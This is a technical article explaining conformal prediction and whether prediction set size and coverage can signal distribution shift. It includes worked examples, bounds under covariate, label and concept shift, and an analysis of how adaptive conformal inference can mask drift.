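# Conformal prediction set size and coverage as indicators of distribution shift

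## Prediction sets, coverage and distribution shift

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. For a classifier, the result is a set of labels, and for a model that predicts a number, it is an interval. Statisticians call both prediction sets, and a set's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the truth. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the idea to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. They credit Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) with the "split" version, which requires less computation and which most practitioners now use.

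The promised coverage rate holds only if new data resemble the data used to set the threshold, and deployed models often receive data that do not. The prediction sets may then grow or shrink and coverage may drop, so researchers have proposed both set size and coverage as warnings that a model is getting worse. How useful either warning is depends a good deal on how conformal prediction works.

### Building a prediction set

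Split conformal prediction requires a trained model, a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training, and a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a candidate label fits an input according to the model.

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities to four labels (cat, dog, fox and wolf), and nine labelled photographs are available for calibration. Each photograph's score is one minus the probability assigned to its correct label. Sorted, the scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, the tolerated error rate α is 0.2. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where n is the number of calibration examples and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the eighth smallest score, 0.62.

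For a new photograph, the prediction set contains every label with a score of 0.62 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.38. If the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.50 to dog, 0.40 to wolf, 0.08 to fox and 0.02 to cat, the set is {dog, wolf}. If it assigns 0.97 to dog, the set is {dog}.

Nine examples are far too few. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 1,000 for most purposes. With nine examples and a 95% target, the threshold would be the tenth smallest of nine scores. There is no tenth score, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains all four labels.

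### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

Consider the new photograph's score for its true label, which the user cannot yet compute, alongside the nine calibration scores. If all ten are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 10. The true label falls inside the set exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, so the probability is 8/10. In general:

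P(true label in the set) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1−α

Without ties the probability also stays below 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the method overshoots its target by very little. Ties can only raise coverage.

The argument does not depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage. The sets are then random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. So as long as the data stay exchangeable, a poor model produces large sets but does not change coverage.

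The proof guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. It does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is the rate within a group or for a particular kind of input. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the difference with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and always covered, the other making up 10% and never covered. Overall coverage is still 90%. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that a method guaranteeing 90% coverage at every input, for every distribution, would be nearly useless when inputs vary continuously, because its sets would have to contain, on average, at least 90% of all possible labels.

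### The same set as a list of p-values

The conformal p-value is a second way to write the procedure. For a candidate label y it is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the score of y) / (n+1)

In the example, dog has a score of 0.50. Two calibration scores are at or above that, so its p-value is 3/10. Fox has a score of 0.92 and no calibration scores at or above it, so its p-value is 1/10. The prediction set consists of the labels whose p-value exceeds α, here 0.2. This is the same set that the score threshold gives, because p(y) = 1 − b/(n+1), where b is the number of calibration scores strictly below the score of y. The threshold excludes a label when b ≥ ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which is equivalent to p(y) ≤ α.

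Under exchangeability, the p-value of the true label is close to uniform between 0 and 1, so a long run of small p-values is evidence that the distribution has changed. Conformal test martingales keep a running total of the winnings from bets against uniformity, and can be used to raise an alarm when that total grows large.

### Three scores and what their sizes mean

The score in the example, one minus the softmax probability of the label, is called LAC, for least ambiguous classifier. Softmax is the usual last step in a network and makes its outputs sum to one. The name LAC comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016), which showed that if the probabilities were exactly right, keeping every label whose probability is above one common cut-off would give the smallest average set size for a given coverage.

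LAC can return an empty set when the model is uncertain, so a small set does not always indicate low uncertainty. Suppose a blurred photograph gets probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. No label reaches the threshold of 0.38, so the set is empty. Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to a low coverage target, well-separated classes, and anomalous inputs that fit none of the classes.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead score each label by adding its probability to those of all more probable labels. APS needs its own calibration, which in this example gives a threshold of 0.93. In Angelopoulos and Bates's version, the set adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold, so it is never empty. The dog photograph now gets {dog, wolf, fox}, since dog and wolf together reach only 0.90. The blurred photograph gets all four labels.

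The input on which the classifier is least certain produces zero labels under LAC and four under APS. A batch of such inputs could therefore lower the average set size under LAC and raise it under APS, even with the same model. Anyone monitoring LAC sets should probably count the empty ones separately. Angelopoulos and Bates present APS as a remedy for a different problem, LAC's tendency to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

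For regression, the standard score is the absolute residual, the distance between the true value and the prediction. If the threshold for a temperature forecast is 2.4 degrees, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.4 degrees. Because the width is the same for every input, it gives no information about shift until someone recalibrates. Width is informative before then only if the score adapts to the input. The scaled residual does this by dividing the error by an estimate of the noise at that input. Conformalized quantile regression starts with a model's low and high quantile estimates and moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount.

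### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions that the calibration data and new data come from. Under such a shift, the step in the proof showing that all ranks are equally likely no longer holds.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of label to input stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a diagnostic model for MRI scans that is calibrated on half infants and half adults, then deployed where 5% of patients are infants. Such a shift alone can greatly reduce coverage, even if no individual case becomes harder. In their two-group example, coverage falls from 90% to 70% when the group that is never covered grows from 10% to 30% of the population.

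Under label shift, by contrast, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. During a winter epidemic, for example, influenza might account for 30% of a clinic's patients instead of 5%, with the same symptoms. Sadinle and colleagues construct an example in which one class makes up 95% of cases and another makes up 5%. A rule that controls only total error can then cover the common class almost always and the rare class seldom. If the rare class became common, total coverage would drop.

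Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, after interest rates rise, loan applicants may default more often than last year's applicants with the same incomes and debts, even if the applications look the same as before.

Shifts can also be classified as harmful or benign. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error or miscoverage beyond a stated tolerance, and benign otherwise. The operator has to set this tolerance, for example by requiring coverage of at least 87%. If adult scans are easier for the MRI model than infant scans, the move to a mostly adult hospital raises coverage above its target. A detector that compares inputs would correctly report a shift, but the operator would gain nothing by taking the model offline.

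### What an operator can see, and when

Some quantities are available as soon as the model runs, including the set size or interval width, the share of empty sets, and the p-values of all candidate labels. A set is empty when even the largest of these p-values is at or below α. An operator can also compute p-values from inputs alone, by scoring how unusual each input looks and ranking that score against those of the calibration inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the resulting outlier rule, which wrongly flags at most a share α of inputs from the original distribution.

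Measuring coverage requires the true labels, as does computing the p-value of the true label. Labels can take days to arrive, as with a biopsy result, or years, as with a loan default. Adaptive conformal inference, an online method, also needs labels because it adjusts the nominal error level after each prediction according to whether the set contained the true label. These adjustments move coverage back toward its target, which can hide a shift from an operator who monitors coverage.

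With the model and the threshold fixed, set size depends only on the input, while coverage also depends on the label. Most of the difficulty in using one as a stand-in for the other comes from this difference.

### How much coverage varies without any shift

A predictor calibrated for 90% coverage almost never has a true coverage of exactly 90%, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and an operator has only one. For independent data without ties, the long-run coverage of one calibrated predictor follows a Beta distribution exactly, a result Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk. For n calibration points and a coverage target of 1−α, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance as α(1−α)/(n+2) when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, and the formula is very nearly right otherwise. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 0.0095,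 so true coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

A true coverage of 88.5% is therefore not by itself a sign of drift, since roughly six calibration sets in a hundred would give coverage that low or lower without any drift. The shortfall lasts until someone recalibrates the predictor, so a sensible baseline for drift is the predictor's coverage on a large fresh sample from the original distribution, rather than the nominal 90%.

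Measured coverage varies more, because an operator checks it on a limited number of labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula that combines the variation from calibration and from testing. With 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 labelled test cases, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points. With 200 test cases it is about 2.3 points, so a measured coverage of 86% would not be unusual. Adding test labels reduces only the variation from testing.

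An operator who wants coverage of at least 90% can aim for a higher nominal level, which makes the prediction sets larger. With 1,000 calibration points and a nominal level of about 94%, a predictor's true coverage is at least 90% with probability 95%, according to a bound that Vovk himself calls somewhat crude. The bound assumes independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that exchangeability alone does not support this kind of guarantee for a single calibration set.

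### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether set size and coverage can warn of distribution shift. A proof covers every distribution that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought to test, but an operator cannot use it to check whether those assumptions hold in a given clinic or bank. In benchmark experiments, researchers have the labels, so they can change the data on purpose and check whether set size moved when accuracy fell, but only for the shifts they chose.

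An audit that measures coverage for each group in a real population can reveal failures hidden by the average, but it usually cannot show when they began. Only a record of forecasts and outcomes in the order they occurred can show whether the prediction sets widened before or after the errors. In working systems, it also matters how late the labels arrive, how many false alarms staff will tolerate, and whether anyone acts on an alarm.

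## What can be proved about coverage and set size when the data change

Several exact results about coverage and set size still hold after a distribution shift. Most concern a fixed model with a fixed threshold, which is what an operator normally has between recalibrations.

### Coverage under a new distribution

Let q be the threshold, and let F_new(t) be the probability, under the new distribution, that a true label has a score of t or less. Since a set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at most q,

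coverage after the shift = F_new(q)

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives this formula for a single calibrated threshold. Correia and Louizos (2025) average it over possible calibration sets in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. The formula holds for every type of shift, because a shift can change coverage only by changing the scores of true labels.

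Coverage and set size change only when scores cross the threshold. Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves, with its threshold of 0.62, used to give wolf a probability of 0.97 on a certain kind of wolf photograph. After a change of camera, it gives dog 0.50 and wolf 0.40. The top guess is now wrong, but wolf's score of 0.60 is still below the threshold, so the set {dog, wolf} contains the true label. Accuracy has fallen but coverage has not, and the only sign of the change is that the set has grown from one label to two.

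The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. "A score at or below q" is one such event, so

|F_new(q) − F_old(q)| ≤ total variation distance between the old and new true-label scores

If coverage was 90% and the distance is 0.05, coverage after the shift lies between 85% and 95%. No smaller general bound is possible. In Angelopoulos and Bates's two-group example, 0.2 of the probability moves across the threshold, and coverage falls by exactly 0.2. But a shift that only rearranges scores below the threshold can produce a large distance without changing coverage.

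The distance between score distributions is never larger than the distance between the data distributions behind them. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, call this property information monotonicity: applying the same function to data from two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. If a hospital's new scanner stamps a different logo in the corner of each image, the distributions of old and new images do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1. If the classifier ignores that corner and nothing else has changed, the scores and coverage stay the same, but a detector that works on raw images would flag the shift with high confidence.

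The bound is weak as a monitoring tool. It doesn't indicate whether coverage rises or falls, and estimating the distance between true-label scores requires labels from the new distribution, which an operator could use to measure coverage directly. Correia and Louizos consider total variation impractical to estimate from samples and replace it with other distances, including a looser version for unlabelled data. The bound is more useful for reasoning about a shift in advance. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies it to shifts caused by a model's own deployment, such as loan applicants changing their behaviour in response to a lender's model. The calibration sample must still be independent of the model, or the coverage guarantee can fail even before any shift.

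### When the calibration data drift as well

The results so far assume that all the calibration data came from one distribution and that the change came afterwards. In a running system, the calibration data have often been drifting too. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage without assuming anything about how the observations depend on each other.

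Their argument uses swaps. Take the n calibration scores followed by the new score, and exchange the new score with the i-th calibration score. Under exchangeability the swapped sequence has the same distribution as the original. Otherwise, let d_i be the total variation distance between the two. For standard split conformal prediction,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d_1 + … + d_n)/(n+1)

The proof, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also set out, starts from the fact that in any sequence of n+1 scores, at most a fraction α of the scores lie above the sequence's 1−α quantile. A score picked at random from the sequence therefore lies above that quantile with probability at most α. Moving the picked score to last place and treating the result as the real sequence adds an error of at most d_i. Averaging over the picks gives the bound.

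For independent observations, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th observation and the new one. Suppose a forecaster calibrates on 1,000 hourly observations and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation each hour. The bound on lost coverage is then 0.1, so a 90% target guarantees only 80%. Calibrating on the latest 200 hours lowers the bound to 0.02, but gives a noisier threshold. Barber and colleagues generalise this choice of how many recent observations to use by giving each calibration point a weight chosen in advance, such as one that declines with age. If every weight is zero, the bound is also zero, but the intervals are infinitely wide.

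When the data change abruptly between calibration and deployment, the single-threshold bound is better because the swap argument can give a limit almost twice as large. However, the swap argument also covers gradual drift.

Barber and colleagues also prove that, without ties, coverage exceeds its target by less than 1/(n+1) plus the same average distance. Small violations of exchangeability can therefore cause only small errors in coverage, in either direction. Predicting the direction requires further assumptions. Intervals cover too rarely if outcomes become noisier over time, and too often if outcomes become less noisy.

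### What determines set size

For a classifier and new inputs X,

average set size = sum over all labels y of P(score of y for input X ≤ q)

This expression does not include the true label, so an operator can estimate the average set size from unlabelled inputs by counting the labels in each set. With 1,000 independent inputs and a standard deviation of one label in set size, the standard error is about 0.03 labels.

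Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derive a more general formula that also averages over calibration sets:

expected set size = ∫ P(threshold ≥ r) · m(r) dr

Here m(r) is the sum, over all candidate labels, of the density of each label's score at r for a new input. The calibration data affect only the first factor, and the new inputs affect only the second. The formula requires the calibration scores to be independent of the test scores but not to have the same distribution, so it still holds after a shift.

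The practical estimates that Dhillon and colleagues build from it do need a shared distribution. Their motivating case is a company using its own labelled data to predict the set sizes a customer will see. On ten regression and ten classification datasets, the predictions came close to the average set sizes over 1,000 random splits, with one exception. If the customer's inputs differ from the company's, the prediction describes the wrong population. It could still serve as a baseline, because a gap between predicted and observed size too large to be explained by sampling error suggests that the inputs have changed.

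Intervals based on the absolute residual are an extreme case because they all have the same width. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates a score that also gives intervals of constant width, the absolute value of the outcome, with outcomes that become noisier as the input x rises from 0 to 1. With 500 calibration points spread evenly over that range, the intervals extended 2.51 on either side of zero and covered 90.0% of test cases. When the test inputs instead clustered at low x, coverage rose to 94.6% and the half-width stayed at 2.51. Recalibrating on the new inputs reduced the half-width to 2.13. Under the reverse shift, from clustered to evenly spread inputs, the half-width would stay at 2.13, and the simulation's assumptions imply that coverage would fall to about 84%.

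### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Once the model and threshold are fixed, set size depends only on the input. A concept shift that does not change the distribution of inputs therefore does not change the distribution of set sizes. The same holds for the average size, the share of empty sets, and every other statistic an operator could compute without labels.

A lender's model might always return a single label, default or repayment, and be right for 90% of applicants. If every applicant's outcome were reversed, coverage would drop to 10%, but every set would still contain one label. Such a reversal is unrealistic, but it shows that coverage can fall by almost any amount without a change in set size. The lender would receive the same applications in both cases, so no test on unlabelled applications, conformal or otherwise, could detect the reversal.

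Outside knowledge can still limit how much coverage could have changed. If a rise in interest rates changes the outcomes of at most 6% of applicants, coverage can move by at most 6 percentage points, because the prediction sets stay the same and at most 6% of the true labels differ. The lender would have to get the 6% limit from knowledge of lending.

Real concept shifts probably seldom leave the inputs unchanged. For example, higher interest rates affect who applies for loans as well as whether borrowers repay, and set sizes may change because the applicants differ. Such a change in set size is not a reliable guide to how much repayment behaviour has changed.

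### The same uncertainty, two different averages

As with the blurred photograph, growing uncertainty can shrink sets under LAC and enlarge them under APS. Suppose LAC includes every label with a probability of at least 0.35, and APS, without randomisation, includes the fewest labels whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

| Model output | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 | 1 |
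| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 | 3 |

Uncertainty grows from the top row to the bottom. Suppose that 50% of inputs produce the output in the first row, 30% the second and 20% the third. The average set size is then 1.1 labels under LAC and 1.7 under APS. If the shares change to 20%, 30% and 50%, the LAC average falls to 0.8 and the APS average rises to 2.3. The LAC average can also rise with uncertainty. It would have risen to 1.4 if all the inputs that left the first row had moved to the second.

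Coverage makes the comparison worse for anyone waiting for larger sets. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, LAC coverage falls from 72% to 45% in this example, because an empty set never contains the truth. APS coverage rises from 92% to 95%. So the average that fell accompanied a large loss of coverage, and the average that rose accompanied none. (A 0.35 cut-off is too strict for a 90% target on these inputs, but the mechanism is the same at other cut-offs.)

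Empty sets can occur without shift. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiments, which involved no shift, the average LAC set had fewer than one label on six of the ten classification datasets, so some sets must have been empty. The average APS set also had fewer than one label on three datasets. APS can return empty sets because its original version randomises whether to include the last label. If the top label has a probability of 0.99 and the threshold is 0.9, this version returns an empty set about 9% of the time. Its empty sets therefore come from inputs on which the model is very confident, unlike LAC's.

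An overconfident model can make set size misleading under both scores. Suppose that after a shift the model outputs (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for every input but is right only 60% of the time. Both methods then return one label per input, so coverage is 60%. The average set size falls to 1, from 1.1 with one score and 1.7 with the other, and an operator could easily mistake this for an improvement.

### Set size as a measure of uncertainty

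There are theoretical reasons to treat set size as a measure of uncertainty. Set size is usually compared with Shannon entropy, the expected value of −log p, where p is the probability of the label that occurs. Entropy is 0 if the input determines the label and about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if ten labels are equally likely.

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, prove three upper bounds on the entropy of the label given the input. The simplest uses only set size. With K labels, an error rate α below one half, and h(α) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α, it is

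entropy ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − size) | miss] + (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) · E[log size | hit]

With ten labels, a 90% target and a large calibration set, if every prediction set contains exactly one label, the entropy of the label given the input is at most about 0.54 nats. Small sets therefore show that the input largely determines the label, but a poor model can produce large sets even when this is true.

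All three bounds rely on the conformal guarantee to substitute the target error rate α for the actual one, so they require exchangeable data. The simple bound comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which still holds after a shift if the actual miscoverage rate replaces α. An operator needs labels to know that rate. If the one-label sets now miss the true label 40% of the time, the bound rises from 0.54 to 1.55 nats, although the sets still contain one label each.

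Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, obtain a more exact relation for LAC-type sets. They charge a prediction set one unit for each label it contains and 1/λ units if it misses the truth, where λ is the probability cut-off. The lowest achievable average cost, given the true label probabilities, is what they call the conformal entropy H_λ. Averaged over all λ between 0 and 1, it equals Shannon entropy plus one. For a fixed cut-off,

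average set size = H_λ − ε/λ + D

where ε is the actual miscoverage and D is the extra cost due to errors in the model's probabilities. This identity does not require calibration and test data to share a distribution, and it shows how set size can miss a rise in uncertainty. Take a cut-off of 0.35 and a model that outputs (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). While those probabilities are correct, H_λ is 1.14 and ε/λ is 0.14, which gives a set size of 1. Suppose a concept shift changes the true probabilities to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). H_λ rises to 2.14, but ε/λ rises to 1.14, and the set size is still 1. (D is zero in both cases, because the best set is still the top label alone.) The conformal entropy has nearly doubled, and the extra misses cancel the increase exactly.

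Zhang and Bates's main theorem concerns information gain, measured by how much the average prediction set shrinks when a model receives additional features. The reduction lies between two measures of the information in those features, up to model error and a term equal to the difference in miscoverage between the two predictors divided by the cut-off λ. If calibration and test data are independent draws from one distribution, both predictors miss at a rate close to α, and the miscoverage term shrinks in expectation in proportion to 1/√n. After a shift, the term need not shrink as n grows. It can also be large when there are many classes, because λ is then often small. At λ = 0.02, a difference of 10 percentage points in miscoverage makes the term equal to five labels.

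Their experiments covered 11 synthetic, tabular and image settings, and violations of the bounds became smaller as the samples grew. They compared models with more and less information on the same population, with each model calibrated for its own inputs. The results are good evidence that set size measures how informative a set of features is, but much weaker evidence about one deployed model before and after a shift.

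Zhang and Bates prove that blurring or otherwise degrading the inputs cannot make sets smaller on average, except by an amount that depends on model error and the change in miscoverage divided by λ. If a camera's lens deteriorates and someone recalibrates on the blurred images, miscoverage stays near its target and the sets should not shrink much. The proof also covers a threshold set before the blur, but miscoverage may then have risen. With a cut-off λ of 0.35, a rise of 10 percentage points would allow the average set to shrink by almost 0.3 labels. Experiments are needed to show how set size changes on corrupted images in practice.

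### Expected movements by type of shift

Label shift is the one case where an operator can calculate the changes in coverage and average set size in advance, because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The new coverage and average size are averages of the old per-class values, weighted by the new class frequencies. Suppose a clinic's model covers 62% of influenza cases with an average of 1.2 labels per set, and 92% of other cases with an average of 1.4. If influenza grows from 5% to 30% of patients, coverage falls from 90.5% to 83%, while average size falls from 1.39 to 1.34. An operator who expected harm to make the sets larger would miss this drop in coverage.

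The table gives the movements to expect with a fixed model and threshold.

| Shift | Set size or interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift to harder inputs, model's probabilities still accurate | APS: rises. LAC: may rise at first, then falls as sets become empty | APS: little change. LAC: usually falls |
| Covariate shift to harder inputs, model overconfident | Little change, or a fall | Falls |
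| Covariate shift to easier inputs | Usually falls, but LAC can rise if fewer sets are empty | Usually holds or rises |
| Covariate shift, intervals from absolute residuals | No change until recalibration | Can rise or fall |
| Label shift | Moves toward the average size for the classes that became more common | Moves toward the coverage of those classes |
| Concept shift, inputs unchanged | No change | Usually falls, possibly very far |
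| Concept shift, inputs also changed | Moves only because of the inputs | Can rise or fall, and size does not reveal which |
| Change only in features that the model ignores and that have no bearing on the label | No change | No change |

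## Adaptive conformal inference and the drift it can hide

An operator who learns each true label soon after the prediction can adjust the threshold over time. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a rule that adjusts it after every prediction, based on whether the prediction set contained the true label. Because the rule restores coverage after almost any shift, an operator has to look for signs of drift other than a loss of coverage.

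### The update and its guarantee

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level α_t. Let err_t be 1 if the prediction set at step t misses the true label and 0 if it contains it. Then

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is a step size that the operator chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. A lower α_t means a higher threshold and a larger set.

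The proof of the long-run guarantee starts by showing that α_t cannot wander far. If it drops below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the next prediction is a hit and α_t rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is a miss and α_t falls. A single step changes α_t by less than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Summing the update over T steps gives

α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses)

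and dividing by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ) / (γT)

For α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and one point after 18,100. The limit on excess misses is tighter. Since α_t can't fall below −0.005, the total number of misses never exceeds the nominal 10% of predictions by more than 21.

This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, and for any model, even one that has stopped working.

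### Why coverage no longer measures the model

With a 90% target, ACI's update rule guarantees long-run coverage of 90% whether the model is good or bad, so that coverage is no evidence that the model is still good.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point to the extreme case of a method that returns only empty sets or the whole number line. If it returns the whole line with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise, it achieves exactly 90% long-run coverage without using the data.

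Cumulative regret is a stricter measure than average coverage. It adds up the absolute gap at each step between the target and the actual probability of coverage, given everything that has already happened. Suppose the target is 90%, and the prediction sets are certain to cover the outcome on nine steps out of ten and certain to miss it on the tenth. The gap is 0.1 on each of the nine steps and 0.9 on the tenth, so it averages 0.18 even though average coverage is perfect. Regret is useful in theory and in simulations, but an operator can't compute it directly because it depends on coverage probabilities, and the operator sees only whether each set covered the outcome.

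### A worked example: the noise doubles

Suppose a forecaster's residuals are normal with standard deviation 1 during calibration, and the standard deviation then doubles to 2. A 90% interval based on the calibration residuals extends 1.645 on either side of the forecast. After the shift, about 41% of outcomes fall outside it. Restoring 90% coverage requires a half-width of 3.29. Only about one calibration residual in a thousand was that large, so α_t must fall from 0.1 to about 0.001.

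With γ = 0.005, that fall takes about 20 more misses than the nominal rate would produce. If the miss rate stayed at 41%, α_t would drop by 0.00155 per step on average, and the fall would take 64 steps. It takes longer because the miss rate declines as the intervals widen. The table shows the average path, ignoring random fluctuations and assuming a very large calibration set.

| Steps since the shift | α_t | Half-width | Current miss rate |
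|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.645 | 41% |
| 37 | 0.050 | 1.96 | 33% |
| 86 | 0.010 | 2.58 | 20% |
| 114 | 0.002 | 3.09 | 12% |

With only 500 calibration scores, the interval becomes infinite once α_t drops below 1/501, or about 0.002. This forecaster needs a lower level than that, so ACI cannot settle there and alternates between finite intervals that miss too often and infinite ones, which can't miss. For a typical calibration set that the operator never refreshes, roughly 30% of the intervals are infinite and the finite ones miss about 14% of the time, which gives 90% coverage overall.

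The forecasts are now much worse, and a dashboard that shows only long-run coverage would look normal.

### Where the signal goes

The summed update also holds over any stretch of W predictions:

shortfall in coverage = (fall in α_t) / (γW)

The path of α_t and short-window coverage therefore contain the same information. In the example, coverage over the first 50 predictions after the shift is about 65%, far outside the usual variation of about 4 points. Coverage is about 86% over a 500-prediction window that includes the whole adjustment, and 89.6% over 5,000 predictions, where the drop is too small to notice.

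Gibbs and Candès plot coverage over a window of 500 trading days centred on each date. This suits a retrospective chart, but an operator monitoring live would have to wait 250 trading days to compute today's value.

α_t can be tracked without a window, but it is noisy. While the calibration scores still represent new data, it fluctuates around 0.1 with a standard deviation of roughly √(γα(1−α)/2), or 0.015 here. A value of 0.05 would be unusual then, and the average path reaches it about 37 steps after the shift. By that point the intervals are only 19% wider, so width reacts more slowly at first. Infinite intervals typically start after about 90 steps.

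Under ACI, even a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged can affect width, because ACI uses misses to adjust its threshold. But identifying a miss requires a label, so width cannot reflect such a shift before the labels arrive.

If the operator keeps replacing old calibration scores with recent ones, α_t recovers as well. Once all the calibration residuals come from after the shift, the right level is 0.1 again. Climbing back from 0.001 takes at least 198 steps. During those steps ACI covers too often, which cancels the 20 extra misses in the long-run count. The half-width stays near 3.29. Someone who looks at α_t a year later would see no sign of the shift, even though the intervals would still be twice as wide as before it.

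The score can also compensate for a shift before α_t does. If the residuals are scaled by a good forecast of the noise, a doubling of the noise immediately doubles the width of the intervals, and α_t hardly moves. Gibbs and Candès found that such a score gave much steadier coverage on stock volatility. A flat α_t therefore shows only that the score and the calibration data are adjusting to any shift.

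### Reaction speed and noise

A larger γ shortens the delay. With γ = 0.05, ACI needs only about two excess misses to recover from the doubling of noise, which takes at least seven steps. With γ = 0.001, recovery would take more than 300. But at γ = 0.05 the ordinary fluctuation of α_t grows to about 0.05, and three misses in a row are enough to produce an infinite interval when nothing has changed. With γ = 0.1, two are enough. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) ran ACI with γ = 0.1 on stock returns and found that it kept coverage very close to target by frequently returning infinite sets.

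Gibbs and Candès bound the average squared error in coverage under a simplified model of a changing environment. The bound is smallest when γ = √(2D), where D is the average change per step in the level that would give exact coverage. This formula would give their choice of γ = 0.005 if that level jumped by 0.1 once every 8,000 steps. In practice D is unknown, and they chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable paths in their experiments.

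Improvements take much longer to appear than deterioration. If the noise halved instead of doubling, α_t would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.41. At γ = 0.005, each hit raises it by only 0.0005, so the rise takes more than 600 steps, and the intervals are wider than necessary throughout.

### Running several step sizes together

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), which avoids choosing a single step size γ. It runs eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and uses a weighted average of their working levels.

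The weights depend on recent performance. After each outcome, the method finds the highest error level at which the set would still have contained that outcome, and penalises each copy for its distance from that level. At a 90% target, the penalty per unit of distance is nine times larger for a copy that missed than for one that covered. A copy's weight shrinks exponentially with its penalty. The method also redistributes a small share of the total weight evenly at every step, so that a copy whose step size has done badly for a long time can regain weight quickly.

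DtACI's weighted average step size is an additional sign of drift. In one simulation, the mean of the data alternated between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, then returned to the small swings. DtACI's average step size rose when the large swings began and fell after they ended. An earlier method, AgACI, which weights all past losses about equally, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again. Gibbs and Candès use the average step size to explain how the methods behave but do not test it as an alarm. It is probably a better indicator of how fast conditions are changing than of how bad the model has become, since the step size would shrink again if the model were consistently poor.

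Their paper also addresses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues (2022) that ACI may reach its target coverage by alternating between sets that are too small and too large. If so, coverage should be too high when α_t is low and too low when α_t is high. On stock data, however, coverage was close to 90% at nearly all levels of DtACI's α_t. This is some reason to read α_t as an estimate of the level currently needed, at least for DtACI on similar data.

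### Control-style updates

Conformal PID, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, borrows its structure from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. Its simplest part, quantile tracking, adjusts the score threshold q_t directly:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η(err_t − α)

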